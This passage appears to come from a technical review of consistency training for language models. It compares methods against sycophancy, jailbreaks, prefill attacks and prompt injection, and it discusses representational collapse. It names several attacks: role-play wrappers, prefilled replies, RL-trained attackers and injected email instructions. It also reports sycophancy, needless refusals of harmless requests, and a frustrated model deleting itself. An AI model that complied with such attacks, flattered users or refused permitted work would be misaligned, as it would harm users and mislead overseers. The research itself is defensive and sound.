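Paraphrases are harder still, because rewording breaks up the clean prompt, while an added wrapper leaves it intact. In the last two rows of the table, ACT would train one to three tokens and leave the rest unmatched, even though the response can draw on all of them. Chat models provide a few more shared tokens because they put the same markers after every user message to show where the reply begins. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, matched only these markers, typically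 about six tokens, for prompts that were complete rewrites of each other. That may be enough for a choice between refusing and complying, which a model can make before it produces its first word. An answer that depends on details of the question also needs information from earlier tokens.

### ACT and BCT against sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on the questions from the original BCT experiment, with a user's wrong guess in the wrapped prompt. They tested on MMLU, again with wrong guesses, and measured accuracy on the unmodified questions. The table gives percentages for each method's best run in a search over learning rates.

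| Model | Avoided the suggested answer: untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

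The methods performed about equally on the Gemma models, differing by at most 2.4 points in avoiding the suggested answer. The published margins of error, about one point either way, account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so gaps this small are weak evidence of which method is better.

As with patching, a model's ordinary errors limit how often it can avoid the suggested option. By the same estimate as before, the ceiling for Gemma 3 27B is about 94%. On the Gemma models, ACT closed 40 to 55% of the gap to the estimated ceiling, and BCT closed 34 to 45%. On Gemini, ACT closed about 6% and BCT closed 30%. ACT's gain there was within the margin of error, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so there is little evidence that ACT helped Gemini, the strongest model in the study.

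Training also achieved less than patching. Gemma 2 2B avoided 64% of suggestions after ACT, compared with 86% when every layer was patched. The trained states only approximate the clean ones, and the model can still use the guess's tokens when it responds.

ACT raised Gemma 3 27B's MMLU accuracy by almost two points, although it never trains on answers. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant text may leave more attention for the relevant text, or that ACT prepares the model for multiple-choice questions. But Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, so neither effect is reliable.

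Irpan and colleagues also tested whether ACT needs to change the whole network. When they updated only the weights in the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the model avoided 60.0% of the suggestions, compared with 64.0% when they updated all the layers. Its MMLU accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 58.6%. The harmonic mean of the two scores fell from 0.612 to 0.600. They conclude that the computation behind sycophancy is not confined to the later layers. The result suggests this, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the restricted run reduced general accuracy less.

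### Fewer jailbreaks or fewer needless refusals

The two methods differed much more on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role-play, extra text or long lists of harmless requests. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table shows the average success rate of attacks on two test sets, and the average share of harmless requests answered on two others. These harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so they test for needless refusals.

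| Model | Attack success: untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

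BCT stopped more attacks than ACT on every model, but it also caused more refusals of harmless requests. On Gemini, it blocked about 32 more attacks per hundred than ACT did and refused about 13 more harmless requests per hundred. The harmless sets contain only 191 prompts, so ACT's 5.5-point increase in refusals over the untrained Gemini could be chance, but BCT's 18-point increase is too large for that. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest, because most of their requests don't look harmful.

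The table shows one setting per method, chosen on validation data for the best balance of safety and helpfulness. Other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with fewer needless refusals. A milder BCT run might therefore match ACT's attack rate without refusing more harmless requests than ACT, in which case ACT would have no advantage. Irpan and colleagues also did not add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data, the usual remedy for needless refusals.

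They speculate that ACT learns to recognise unsafe prompts precisely but misses many of them. Some of the misses may also have a simpler explanation. ACT trains on the matching suffix, which is very short when a jailbreak adds text at the end. BCT produced direct, fairly uniform refusals like those in its training targets. After ACT, Gemini gave more explanation and more often stayed in the role the user had assigned while withholding the dangerous content.

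Training Gemini with both losses gave an attack success rate of 6.6% and an answer rate of 75.7%, almost the same as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient dominated ACT's because they kept the loss weights that had worked best for each method separately. This is plausible because their optimiser, AdamW, scales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying a single loss by a constant hardly matters, whereas with two losses the constant strongly affects how much each one contributes to the update.

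Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it simplifies training. It runs on ordinary fine-tuning tools, whereas ACT requires access to the model's activations.

### Matching MLP activations and attention patterns

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matched quantities inside the layers instead of the residual stream. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) uses the wide vector that an MLP computes before it shrinks the result back to the size of the residual stream. For an input $x$, this vector is

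$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x$$

SiLU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The loss is the cosine distance between the clean and wrapped vectors, averaged over layers and shared tokens. Gautam and colleagues froze the MLP weights and trained adapters only in the attention layers. Training therefore had to change what the attention layers pass to the MLPs so that the MLPs responded to both prompts in the same way.

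Gautam and colleagues compared several distance measures on Gemma 3 4B, using the biased reasoning rate from the original BCT work. Training with cosine distance lowered the rate from 53 points to 7, mean squared error lowered it to 16, and mean squared error on vectors scaled to length one lowered it to 36. The scaled version probably did worse than cosine distance because averaging over thousands of coordinates makes its loss thousands of times smaller. Gautam and colleagues instead argue that scaling destroys useful information about magnitude, but cosine distance ignores magnitude too.

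Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where the model looks. At each token, every attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. AttCT measures how far these weights differ between the two prompts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Suppose a head puts all its weight on the question in the clean prompt, but splits its weight equally between the question and the guess in the wrapped one. If the guess's weight in the clean prompt is counted as zero, $M$ is 0.75 for the question and 0.25 for the guess, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.22. The KL divergence from the wrapped weights to the clean ones would be infinite, because the guess has zero weight in the clean prompt. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about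 0.69. Gautam and colleagues chose it over six alternatives because it stayed bounded and gave the smoothest training.

The table shows how much of the original biased reasoning rate remained after training on 4,000 sycophancy prompts, averaged over five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

| Method | What it matches | Remaining on held-out questions | Remaining on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
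| BCT | Response | 78% | 95% |
| ACT | Residual stream | 4% | 3% |
| MLPCT | MLP activations | 19% | 10% |
| AttCT | Attention weights | 2% | 9% |

All three ways of matching internal states nearly eliminated the effect of the guess, while BCT hardly reduced it. But Chua and colleagues had cut it by 86% with BCT, and Irpan and colleagues found BCT as good as ACT on the Gemma models. A single pass over 4,000 prompts with a small adapter was probably too little training for BCT, so its poor result here reflects that recipe more than the method. The results for ACT also depend on the set-up. It removed nearly all of the effect on Gemma 3 4B here, but by the estimate above it closed less than half of the gap when Irpan and colleagues trained the same model.

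The gains on jailbreaks were smaller and less even. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, AttCT lowered the average attack success rate from 35% to 27%, while BCT left it at 36% and MLPCT at 37%. AttCT cut both Gemma models' rates from about 50% to 24% or less, but it raised Qwen3 4B's rate from 6% to 27%. Qwen3 4B had refused almost everything before training, so its rate had much more room to rise than to fall. The paper's evidence on ACT is unusable here because, according to one table, the researchers did not test it on jailbreaks, yet another table lists figures for it identical to BCT's.

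### Faults that develop during the response

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. Gautam and colleagues measured how many percentage points this added to the rate of compliance with harmful requests.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| ACT | 50 | 80 |
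| AttCT | 46 | 36 |
| BCT | 0 | 0 |
| MLPCT and BCT together | 0 | 0 |

Matching prompt states can't work here because the prefill comes after the prompt and can't change them. The distance between the clean and wrapped states is zero before training starts, and so is its gradient, so ACT should have left both models unchanged. The jump on Gemma and the fall of almost nine points in Llama's MMLU accuracy must come from something else in the set-up, perhaps the random dropout in the adapters or rounding errors.

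The form of BCT that succeeded takes the model's probability distribution over the first word of its normal reply, usually the start of a refusal, and trains the model to predict that distribution after every token of the prefill. The model learns to break off and refuse at any point in the prefill. Gautam and colleagues also mixed in refusals from an outside dataset, so consistency training alone doesn't explain why no attacks succeeded. With only 50 test attacks, a true success rate of up to about 6% could also produce no successes.

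Repeated rejection causes a slower failure. Gautam and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a task and answered each attempt with a neutral message such as "I don't think that's right, try again", for 20 turns. The model's replies increasingly resembled expressions of distress. A model judge scored frustration from 0 to 10, and the table shows how often the last reply scored at least 5. In a separate test, the instructions gave the model a command it could use to delete itself, and the last column shows how often it did so.

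| Training | Frustrated on open-ended requests | Frustrated on puzzles | Self-deletion on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% | 47% |
| General instructions | 78% | 47% | 9% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ACT | 90% | 87% | 39% |
| AttCT | 85% | 91% | 43% |
| MLPCT | 89% | 95% | 36% |

BCT ended the frustration on both kinds of task. Its targets were replies to the original question without the rejections, and another model had rewritten some of these replies in a calmer tone, so BCT partly trained the model directly to sound calm. Matching internal states clearly made the frustration worse on open-ended requests. The effect on puzzles is less clear, because there were only 15 of them, ACT's frustration rate was slightly below the untrained model's, and self-deletion fell somewhat with all three methods.

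The original question comes before all the rejections, so its states match perfectly from the start, as they do with a prefill. Gautam and colleagues therefore extended the comparison to the model's latest reply and the user's latest rejection, typically about 600 tokens in all. But the clean prompt contains only the question, so most of those tokens have no true counterpart, and training can produce states unrelated to staying calm.

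They also argue that frustration occupies only a small part of each internal state, so a loss on every coordinate gives it little weight. This argument is less convincing, because the same loss removed sycophancy.

Gautam and colleagues' rule of thumb, derived from these results, is to match states when text around the request causes the fault and each token has a clean counterpart, and to match responses when the fault builds up as the model writes.

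### ACT on reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and BCT has to train on all of it. ACT computes its loss only on the few prompt tokens just before the reasoning starts. Shah and colleagues compared the methods on five open reasoning models, using about 100 pairs per model, each made up of a harmful request and a disguised rewrite that the model had answered before this training.

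The training data also included 100 ordinary instructions, each used as both the clean and the wrapped prompt. For these pairs, the ACT loss measures only how far the model's internal states have drifted from their original values, so it discourages side effects.

For the hardest test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each request and succeeded if any one of them worked. The table shows the share of requests for which the attacker succeeded, and the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

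| Model | Attack success: untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU change: ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | −7.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | −5.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | −3.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | −2.7 | −0.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | −5.8 | −2.4 |

ACT was a stronger defence than BCT on four models and tied on the fifth, the reverse of what Irpan and colleagues found. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by about five points on average, compared with less than two for BCT. The comparison favours ACT somewhat, because Shah and colleagues tuned its adapters for each model and trained for up to 70 passes over the data, while BCT used nearly the same recipe for every model and usually trained for four to six passes. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, BCT did slightly better than ACT on GPT-OSS and Phi-4. Shah and colleagues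 didn't test the jailbreak-trained models on harmless requests that look harmful, so some of ACT's advantage could come from refusing too much.

Neither method worked as well against prompt injection, in which text the model is supposed to process, such as an email, contains its own instructions. Both stopped almost all standard injections on three of the five models. But when trained attackers had eight attempts per example, they still succeeded on 37 to 96% of examples after ACT and 43 to 98% after BCT.

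Shah and colleagues also replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning from the untrained model in favor of complying with the jailbreak. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while BCT lost its effect on most models. ACT succeeded here but failed on prefills because the training data differed. A disguised request changes the states just before the response, but a prefill alone doesn't, so ACT has nothing to learn from it. Once ACT has trained the model to refuse at that point, later tokens can still draw on those states, even after reasoning in favor of complying.

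The learned change seems to be fairly simple. On Qwen3 8B, Shah and colleagues averaged the change ACT made to the states at the shared tokens and used it as a steering vector. At the highest strength they tested, adding the vector made the untrained model refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting it cut the ACT model's refusals to 1%. Adding it also made the untrained model refuse 21% of harmless requests. They found a similar reversal on Qwen3 1.7B, with 56% of harmless requests refused, but only partial effects on the other three models. If one direction mostly determines whether a model refuses, matching the states at a few shared tokens can be enough to train refusal. Giving the same detailed answer to two wordings of a question probably requires much more of the state to match, but Shah and colleagues did not test this.

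## Preventing collapse when paraphrases are pulled together

With paraphrases, a developer may prefer to pull the states for all wordings towards each other instead of towards one fixed target. The simplest loss for this is the average squared distance between the states for two wordings, $x$ and $x'$, of the same request:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|^2$$

This loss never compares two different requests. A model that computes the same state $c$ for every prompt gets $\|c-c\|^2 = 0$, the lowest possible value, even though its states no longer distinguish a chemistry question from a request for a poem. This failure is called representational collapse. Cosine distance allows it too, and so does the general objective from Africa and Mani if training can change both views and the loss has no other term. An easier way to reduce squared distance is to shrink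 the states. Multiplying every state by 0.1 cuts the loss by 99%, but the states for different wordings stay as far apart as before relative to the other distances between states.

Training can cause this collapse in practice. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained on paraphrase pairs with only a consistency loss learned to give the same answer, such as "yes", to every yes-or-no question about medical images. Adding a cross-entropy loss on the correct answer, with equal weight, prevented this, but it requires labelled answers.

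### Complete and dimensional collapse

*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two degrees of collapse: complete collapse, where all inputs get the same vector, and dimensional collapse, where the vectors differ, but only along some of the available directions. The table shows two-coordinate states for five different requests. We assume that all paraphrases of a request share its state, so the alignment loss is zero in every row.

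| States of the five requests | Standard deviation of each coordinate | Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1.6 and 1.6 | 5 and 0 |
| (1, 1) five times | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, detect complete collapse by scaling each vector to length one and measuring the standard deviation of each coordinate across images. The result is zero after complete collapse and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ if the vectors spread evenly in all $d$ dimensions, which is 0.022 for their 2,048-dimensional vectors.

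This test misses the collapse in the second row, where both coordinates vary but always together. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix reveal it because they measure the variance along perpendicular directions. Jing and colleagues computed them for an image model with 128-dimensional outputs and found that a number of them had dropped to almost zero. Since eigenvalues computed from data are rarely exactly zero, *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) counts a direction as collapsed if its eigenvalue is below a small threshold. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) includes alternatives such as the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to add up to one. The exponential of this entropy is roughly the number of directions in use. For two directions, it is 2 if they have equal variance, but only 1.4 if one has 90% of the variance.

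For language models, a fall in this number is ambiguous because successful training on paraphrases should also remove some variation, the part that reflects only the wording. A developer therefore needs to measure the variation between different requests separately and compare it with the untrained model's. Checking several layers also helps, since earlier layers may keep directions that a collapsed layer has lost.

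### How directions disappear

Jing and colleagues derived one cause of dimensional collapse from a network with a single linear layer, $z = Wx$. They trained it to match altered copies of an input while keeping different inputs apart. The weights then change according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\Sigma_{\text{data}} - \Sigma_{\text{change}})$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between inputs, and $\Sigma_{\text{change}}$ is the corresponding covariance of the differences between an input and its altered copy. If the alterations vary more than the inputs do along some direction, the weights for that direction shrink. For example, if the variance is 1 for the inputs and 2 for the alterations, and both matrices are held fixed, the weight decays as $e^{-t}$ and falls to about 5% of its initial value at $t = 3$.

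A similar process could affect paraphrase training. If paraphrases of one request vary more in formality than different requests do, the loss favours removing information about formality from the model's internal state. Removing it is harmless for arithmetic but not for drafting a letter.

Their second cause of collapse doesn't require strong alterations. With two linear layers, a direction's strength in one layer grows in proportion to that strength times the square of its strength in the other layer. If both layers start at 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the first direction initially grows 125 times as fast, so the second can remain negligible. This matters less when fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter because the adapter, though also a product of two matrices, is added to pretrained weights that already use many directions.

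### Remedies from image recognition

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, prevent complete collapse with negative examples. Their method, SimCLR, makes two altered views of each of $N$ images. For a pair of views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

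where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature. The sum covers the matching view and the $2(N-1)$ views of other images. If all vectors are identical, the network can only guess which view matches, and the loss is $\ln(2N-1)$. That is 9.0 for SimCLR's usual batch of 4,096 images. A network that gives matching views a similarity of 1 and all others 0 has a loss of only 0.32 at a temperature of 0.1.

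Negative examples rule out a constant output but allow other shortcuts. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues noticed that a network could match two crops of a photograph by colour alone, because the crops usually have similar colours, so they also distorted the colours. Shared vocabulary allows a similar shortcut in text, because a model can easily tell two paraphrases about green plants from a request about mortgages by their words alone.

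SimSiam, the method of Chen and He, has no negative examples. It passes one view's vector through a small extra network, the predictor, and compares the result $p_1$ with the other view's vector $z_2$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 D\big(p_1,\mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) + \tfrac12 D\big(p_2,\mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big)$$

$D$ is the negative cosine similarity, and sg is again the stop-gradient. To test the method, Chen and He froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its vectors. The classifier reached 67.7% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance. Removing only the predictor also gave 0.1%.

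The stop-gradient alone does not prevent collapse. Suppose two outputs are 1 and 3 and the loss is their squared difference, so the gradients are −4 and 4. If each output in turn serves as the constant target and the two losses are averaged, the gradients become −2 and 2. The updates are half the size but have the same directions, so the outputs still move towards each other. The predictor breaks this symmetry. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports that training also collapses when both sides have a predictor, or when only the side with the stop-gradient has one.

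A constant output would still minimise SimSiam's loss, so its success depends on training never reaching that solution. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, penalise collapse directly instead. Besides the squared distance between matching views, their loss has two terms for each batch of $d$-dimensional vectors:

$$v = \frac1d\sum_j \max(0,\,1-s_j), \qquad c = \frac1d\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

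The variance term $v$ is positive when a coordinate's standard deviation $s_j$ falls below 1. The covariance term $c$ is positive when different coordinates vary together. Each term detects a kind of collapse that the other does not. In the table of five requests, $v$ is about 1 for the identical states and 0 for the states on a line, while $c$ is 0 for the identical states and 6.25 for the line.

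Training collapsed with neither penalty. The linear classifier reached 57.5% on ImageNet with the variance penalty alone and 68.6% with both. Adding the variance penalty to a version of SimSiam without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations within a batch, raised accuracy from 35.1% to 67.3%. Chen and He had found a similarly low accuracy without this step and blamed optimisation difficulties, since the outputs had not collapsed completely. The large gain suggests that a partial loss of variance contributed to the low accuracy.

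### Which remedies carry over to language models

ACT, the method of Irpan and colleagues, rules out the constant solution because its frozen targets differ between requests, and one constant state cannot match them all. For example, if the targets are the five states in the first row of the table, the best constant is (0, 0), and its average squared distance from them is 6.4.

The frozen weights protect against collapse more than the stop-gradient does. If a developer recomputes the target with the current weights, the set-up resembles SimSiam without a predictor and with a gradient through only one view, which Chen and He found also fails. Fine-tuning a language model is much shorter than SimSiam training and starts from states that are already well separated, so it may end before any collapse, but the loss alone does not prevent one.

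For paraphrases, a frozen target again raises the problem of choosing a canonical wording. A possible compromise is to average the initial model's states over several wordings and freeze the result, but there may be no prompt that produces that average, and later layers may not handle it well.

A task loss also makes collapse costly. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions whose correct letters are evenly distributed. If it computes the same final state for every question, its best cross-entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.70 has a cross-entropy of 0.36. If its paraphrases are still an average distance of 0.1 apart, the total losses are

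$$1.39 + \lambda\times 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.36 + \lambda\times 0.1$$

The collapsed model has the lower total loss once the weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 10. A task loss therefore protects against collapse only if the alignment loss is not weighted too heavily.

VICReg's penalties are harder to transfer. A batch of 64 prompts can vary in at most 63 directions, while the residual stream has several thousand dimensions, so the covariance estimates would be poor. VICReg normally used batches of 2,048 images. Removing correlations between a pretrained model's coordinates could also disrupt later layers that rely on them. Bardes and colleagues avoided a similar conflict by applying all three terms to the output of an extra network, which they discarded after training. A language model could use one too, but agreement in that network's output would not guarantee agreement in the states that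 produce the answer.

### Contrastive instruction tuning

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted negative examples to language models in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, using a method called CoIN. Their training set had 52,002 examples from 25 datasets, and each example had an instruction, an input and a desired output. To make a positive example, they replaced the instruction with another hand-written template from the same dataset and left the input and output unchanged. The resulting prompts are fairly safe to treat as equivalent, since people wrote the templates for the same task.

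When the negatives were examples from different tasks, the contrastive loss fell quickly but robustness hardly improved, because the model's states for different tasks were already quite different. Yan and colleagues therefore used negatives with the same instruction but a different input and output. For example, if the instruction is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, a correct sentence and an incorrect one make a hard negative pair. The model can't separate them by the instruction's wording, and training is unlikely to push apart two equivalent requests.

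CoIN compares the states at the last token. For an original example $h$, its paraphrase $h^+$ and negatives $h_j^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

with a temperature of 0.05. Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 and a single negative has 0.8. Dividing by 0.05 gives 18 and 16, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.13. At a temperature of 1 it would be 0.64, close to the 0.69 for identical states. The low temperature thus makes a small gap in similarity count for a lot. If the negative's similarity falls to 0.6, the loss is only 0.002 and training has almost nothing left to correct.

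The contrastive loss depends only on the gap between the similarity of paraphrases and the similarity of negatives. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.8, so a low loss does not show that paraphrases have nearly the same state. The definition of $h$ also includes the desired output. If the last token comes after that output, the model can partly separate the negatives by their answers, without representing the request any better.

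The full objective adds the usual cross-entropy on the desired output, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} + \min\!\left(\lambda,\;\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}}\right)\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}$$

The ratio scales the contrastive term to the size of the cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ caps the weight at 1,000. With a cross-entropy of 0.5 and a contrastive loss of 0.13, the weight is about 4 and both terms contribute 0.5. If the contrastive loss drops to 0.0001, the ratio is 5,000, but the cap holds the weight at 1,000 and the contrastive term contributes only 0.1. The published equation uses max instead of min, but Yan and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as an upper bound. Their results fit that description, since a cap of 1 gave nearly the same accuracy as training without the contrastive loss.

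Yan and colleagues started from Alpaca, an early open assistant from 2023, and compared CoIN with ordinary instruction tuning on the same data. They tested both models on ten language-understanding datasets with unfamiliar instructions, both clean and altered. They report an average gain of 2.5 percentage points, but the averages in their results table imply a gain of 2.9. The table below shows the results by task, with the standard deviation across instructions.

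| Task | Accuracy: ordinary tuning | Accuracy: CoIN | Spread: ordinary tuning | Spread: CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.0% | 90.4% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Inference between sentences | 64.4% | 66.1% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 63.0% | 68.5% | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Judging grammar | 62.0% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 3.9 |

The gains were largest where ordinary tuning left the most variation. On paraphrase recognition, some of the gain may come from better performance on the task itself. Yan and colleagues point out that CoIN trains the model to group texts by meaning, which is close to what this task requires.

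Raising the cap to 100 million lowered accuracy on instructions with typos from 69.4% to 65.0%, slightly below the 65.6% from ordinary tuning. Accuracy on one set of paraphrase-recognition questions fell from 72.4% to 46.2%. Yan and colleagues attribute such losses to interference with the model's ability to generate text. They did not measure the dimensions of the model's states, so these drops are not direct evidence of collapse.

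CoIN is now mainly of historical interest. Alpaca got only about 52% of the test questions right before the extra training, and a gain from that level is weak evidence about the strongest current models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes later work with the same kind of loss. Aissi and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues measured which layers' states differed most between wordings and then trained only those layers, so fewer weights could drift.

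### Training against perturbed states

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, train a model to tolerate changes to its states without pulling pairs of states together. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the states at one layer. They regard the result as a paraphrase that exists only inside the model. Training alternates between two loops:

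1. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and looks for the largest perturbation that barely changes the loss on the reference response.
2. The outer loop keeps that perturbation fixed and trains the weights to produce the reference response despite it.

With $J_0$ as the original loss on the reference response and $J_\delta$ as the loss with the perturbation, the inner loop solves

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon$$

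LAP searches for the largest perturbation that adds at most $\epsilon$ to the loss, whereas ordinary latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation of a limited size. A penalty enforces the limit on added loss and grows for as long as the perturbation exceeds it. If the inner loop met this limit exactly, the outer loop would start with at most $\epsilon$ of added loss to remove. In practice, the limit can be hard to meet. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the penalty's strength kept rising during the inner loop, which indicates that the perturbations still exceeded the limit.

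Fu and Barez chose size as the goal after studying Llama 2 13B Chat on 100 queries, each with ten paraphrases. The wording with the worst response tended to have a state far from the original's. Greater distance went with a larger drop in quality, but the rank correlation was only moderate, at 0.36. They also compared the distance from the original to its worst paraphrase with the average distance between any two paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble the original, whatever the quality of the responses.

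The constraint only requires that one reference response stay about equally likely, so it does not ensure that the perturbed state keeps the same meaning. "What is 2 + 2?" and "How many legs does a horse have?" could meet this requirement if the reference response is "4". To a linear approximation, the constraint also allows a move of any length perpendicular to the gradient, because such a move leaves the answer's probability unchanged.

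A long response makes the constraint stricter, because few other requests would make the same several paragraphs equally likely. Fu and Barez trained on responses to open-ended queries, so the horse example overstates the problem in their setting. Still, a perturbation could make some words of a response less likely and others more likely without changing the total loss. The perturbation also need not correspond to any real prompt. Without the constraint, the average win rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 17.9% to 16.7%, and the worst-case rate fell from 5.0% to 1.6%. These results suggest that the constraint is useful, but they don't show that it preserves meaning.

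The win rate is the estimated probability that GPT-4o mini chooses the model's response over one from GPT-4. The worst-case rate uses the lowest-scoring wording of each query. The table compares LAP with ordinary fine-tuning and with the highest worst-case rate from the other training methods.

| Model | Worst case: ordinary | Worst case: LAP | Worst case: best other method | Average: ordinary | Average: LAP |
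|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.44% | 1.99% | 3.09% | 15.39% | 15.48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 1.59% | 1.64% | 12.62% | 14.05% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.04% | 4.01% | 2.50% | 13.24% | 14.08% |

LAP raised the worst-case rate by about 0.5 to 4 points, but these gains amount to very few queries. The gain on Llama 3 is equivalent to about half a query out of 100 changing from a certain loss to a certain win. The four-point gain on Llama 2 is equivalent to fewer than two, because that test had only 40 queries. The results also seem unstable, because LAP's worst-case rate on Llama 3 was 1.99% in one test and 4.98% in the test of the constraint, although both used the same model and benchmark.

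Llama 3's worst-case score was highest after training it to give a paraphrase the same response it had given to the original query, a method similar to BCT. This training also lowered the average win rate from 15.4% to 11.6%, so a higher worst-case score can accompany poorer responses overall.

### Aligning only verified answers

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, tested which states a model should pull together, using several responses to the same mathematics problem instead of paraphrases. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote ten solutions per problem and a program checked the answers. An extra loss increased the cosine similarity between the correct solutions' last-layer states just before the marker that introduces the final answer. These states already had an average similarity of about 0.84.

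The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3 4B on four sets of competition problems, with the same weight on each extra loss.

| Extra loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Pull correct solutions together | 49.7% |
| Pull all solutions together | 42.6% |
| Push correct and incorrect solutions apart | 41.2% |
| Push incorrect solutions apart from each other | 44.4% |
| Push all solutions apart | 45.3% |
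| Pull correct solutions together and push all apart | 39.9% |

Aligning correct solutions added eight points, while aligning all solutions added less than one. This is probably because correct solutions share an answer, so their states should agree just before they give it, whereas wrong solutions may be about to give different answers.

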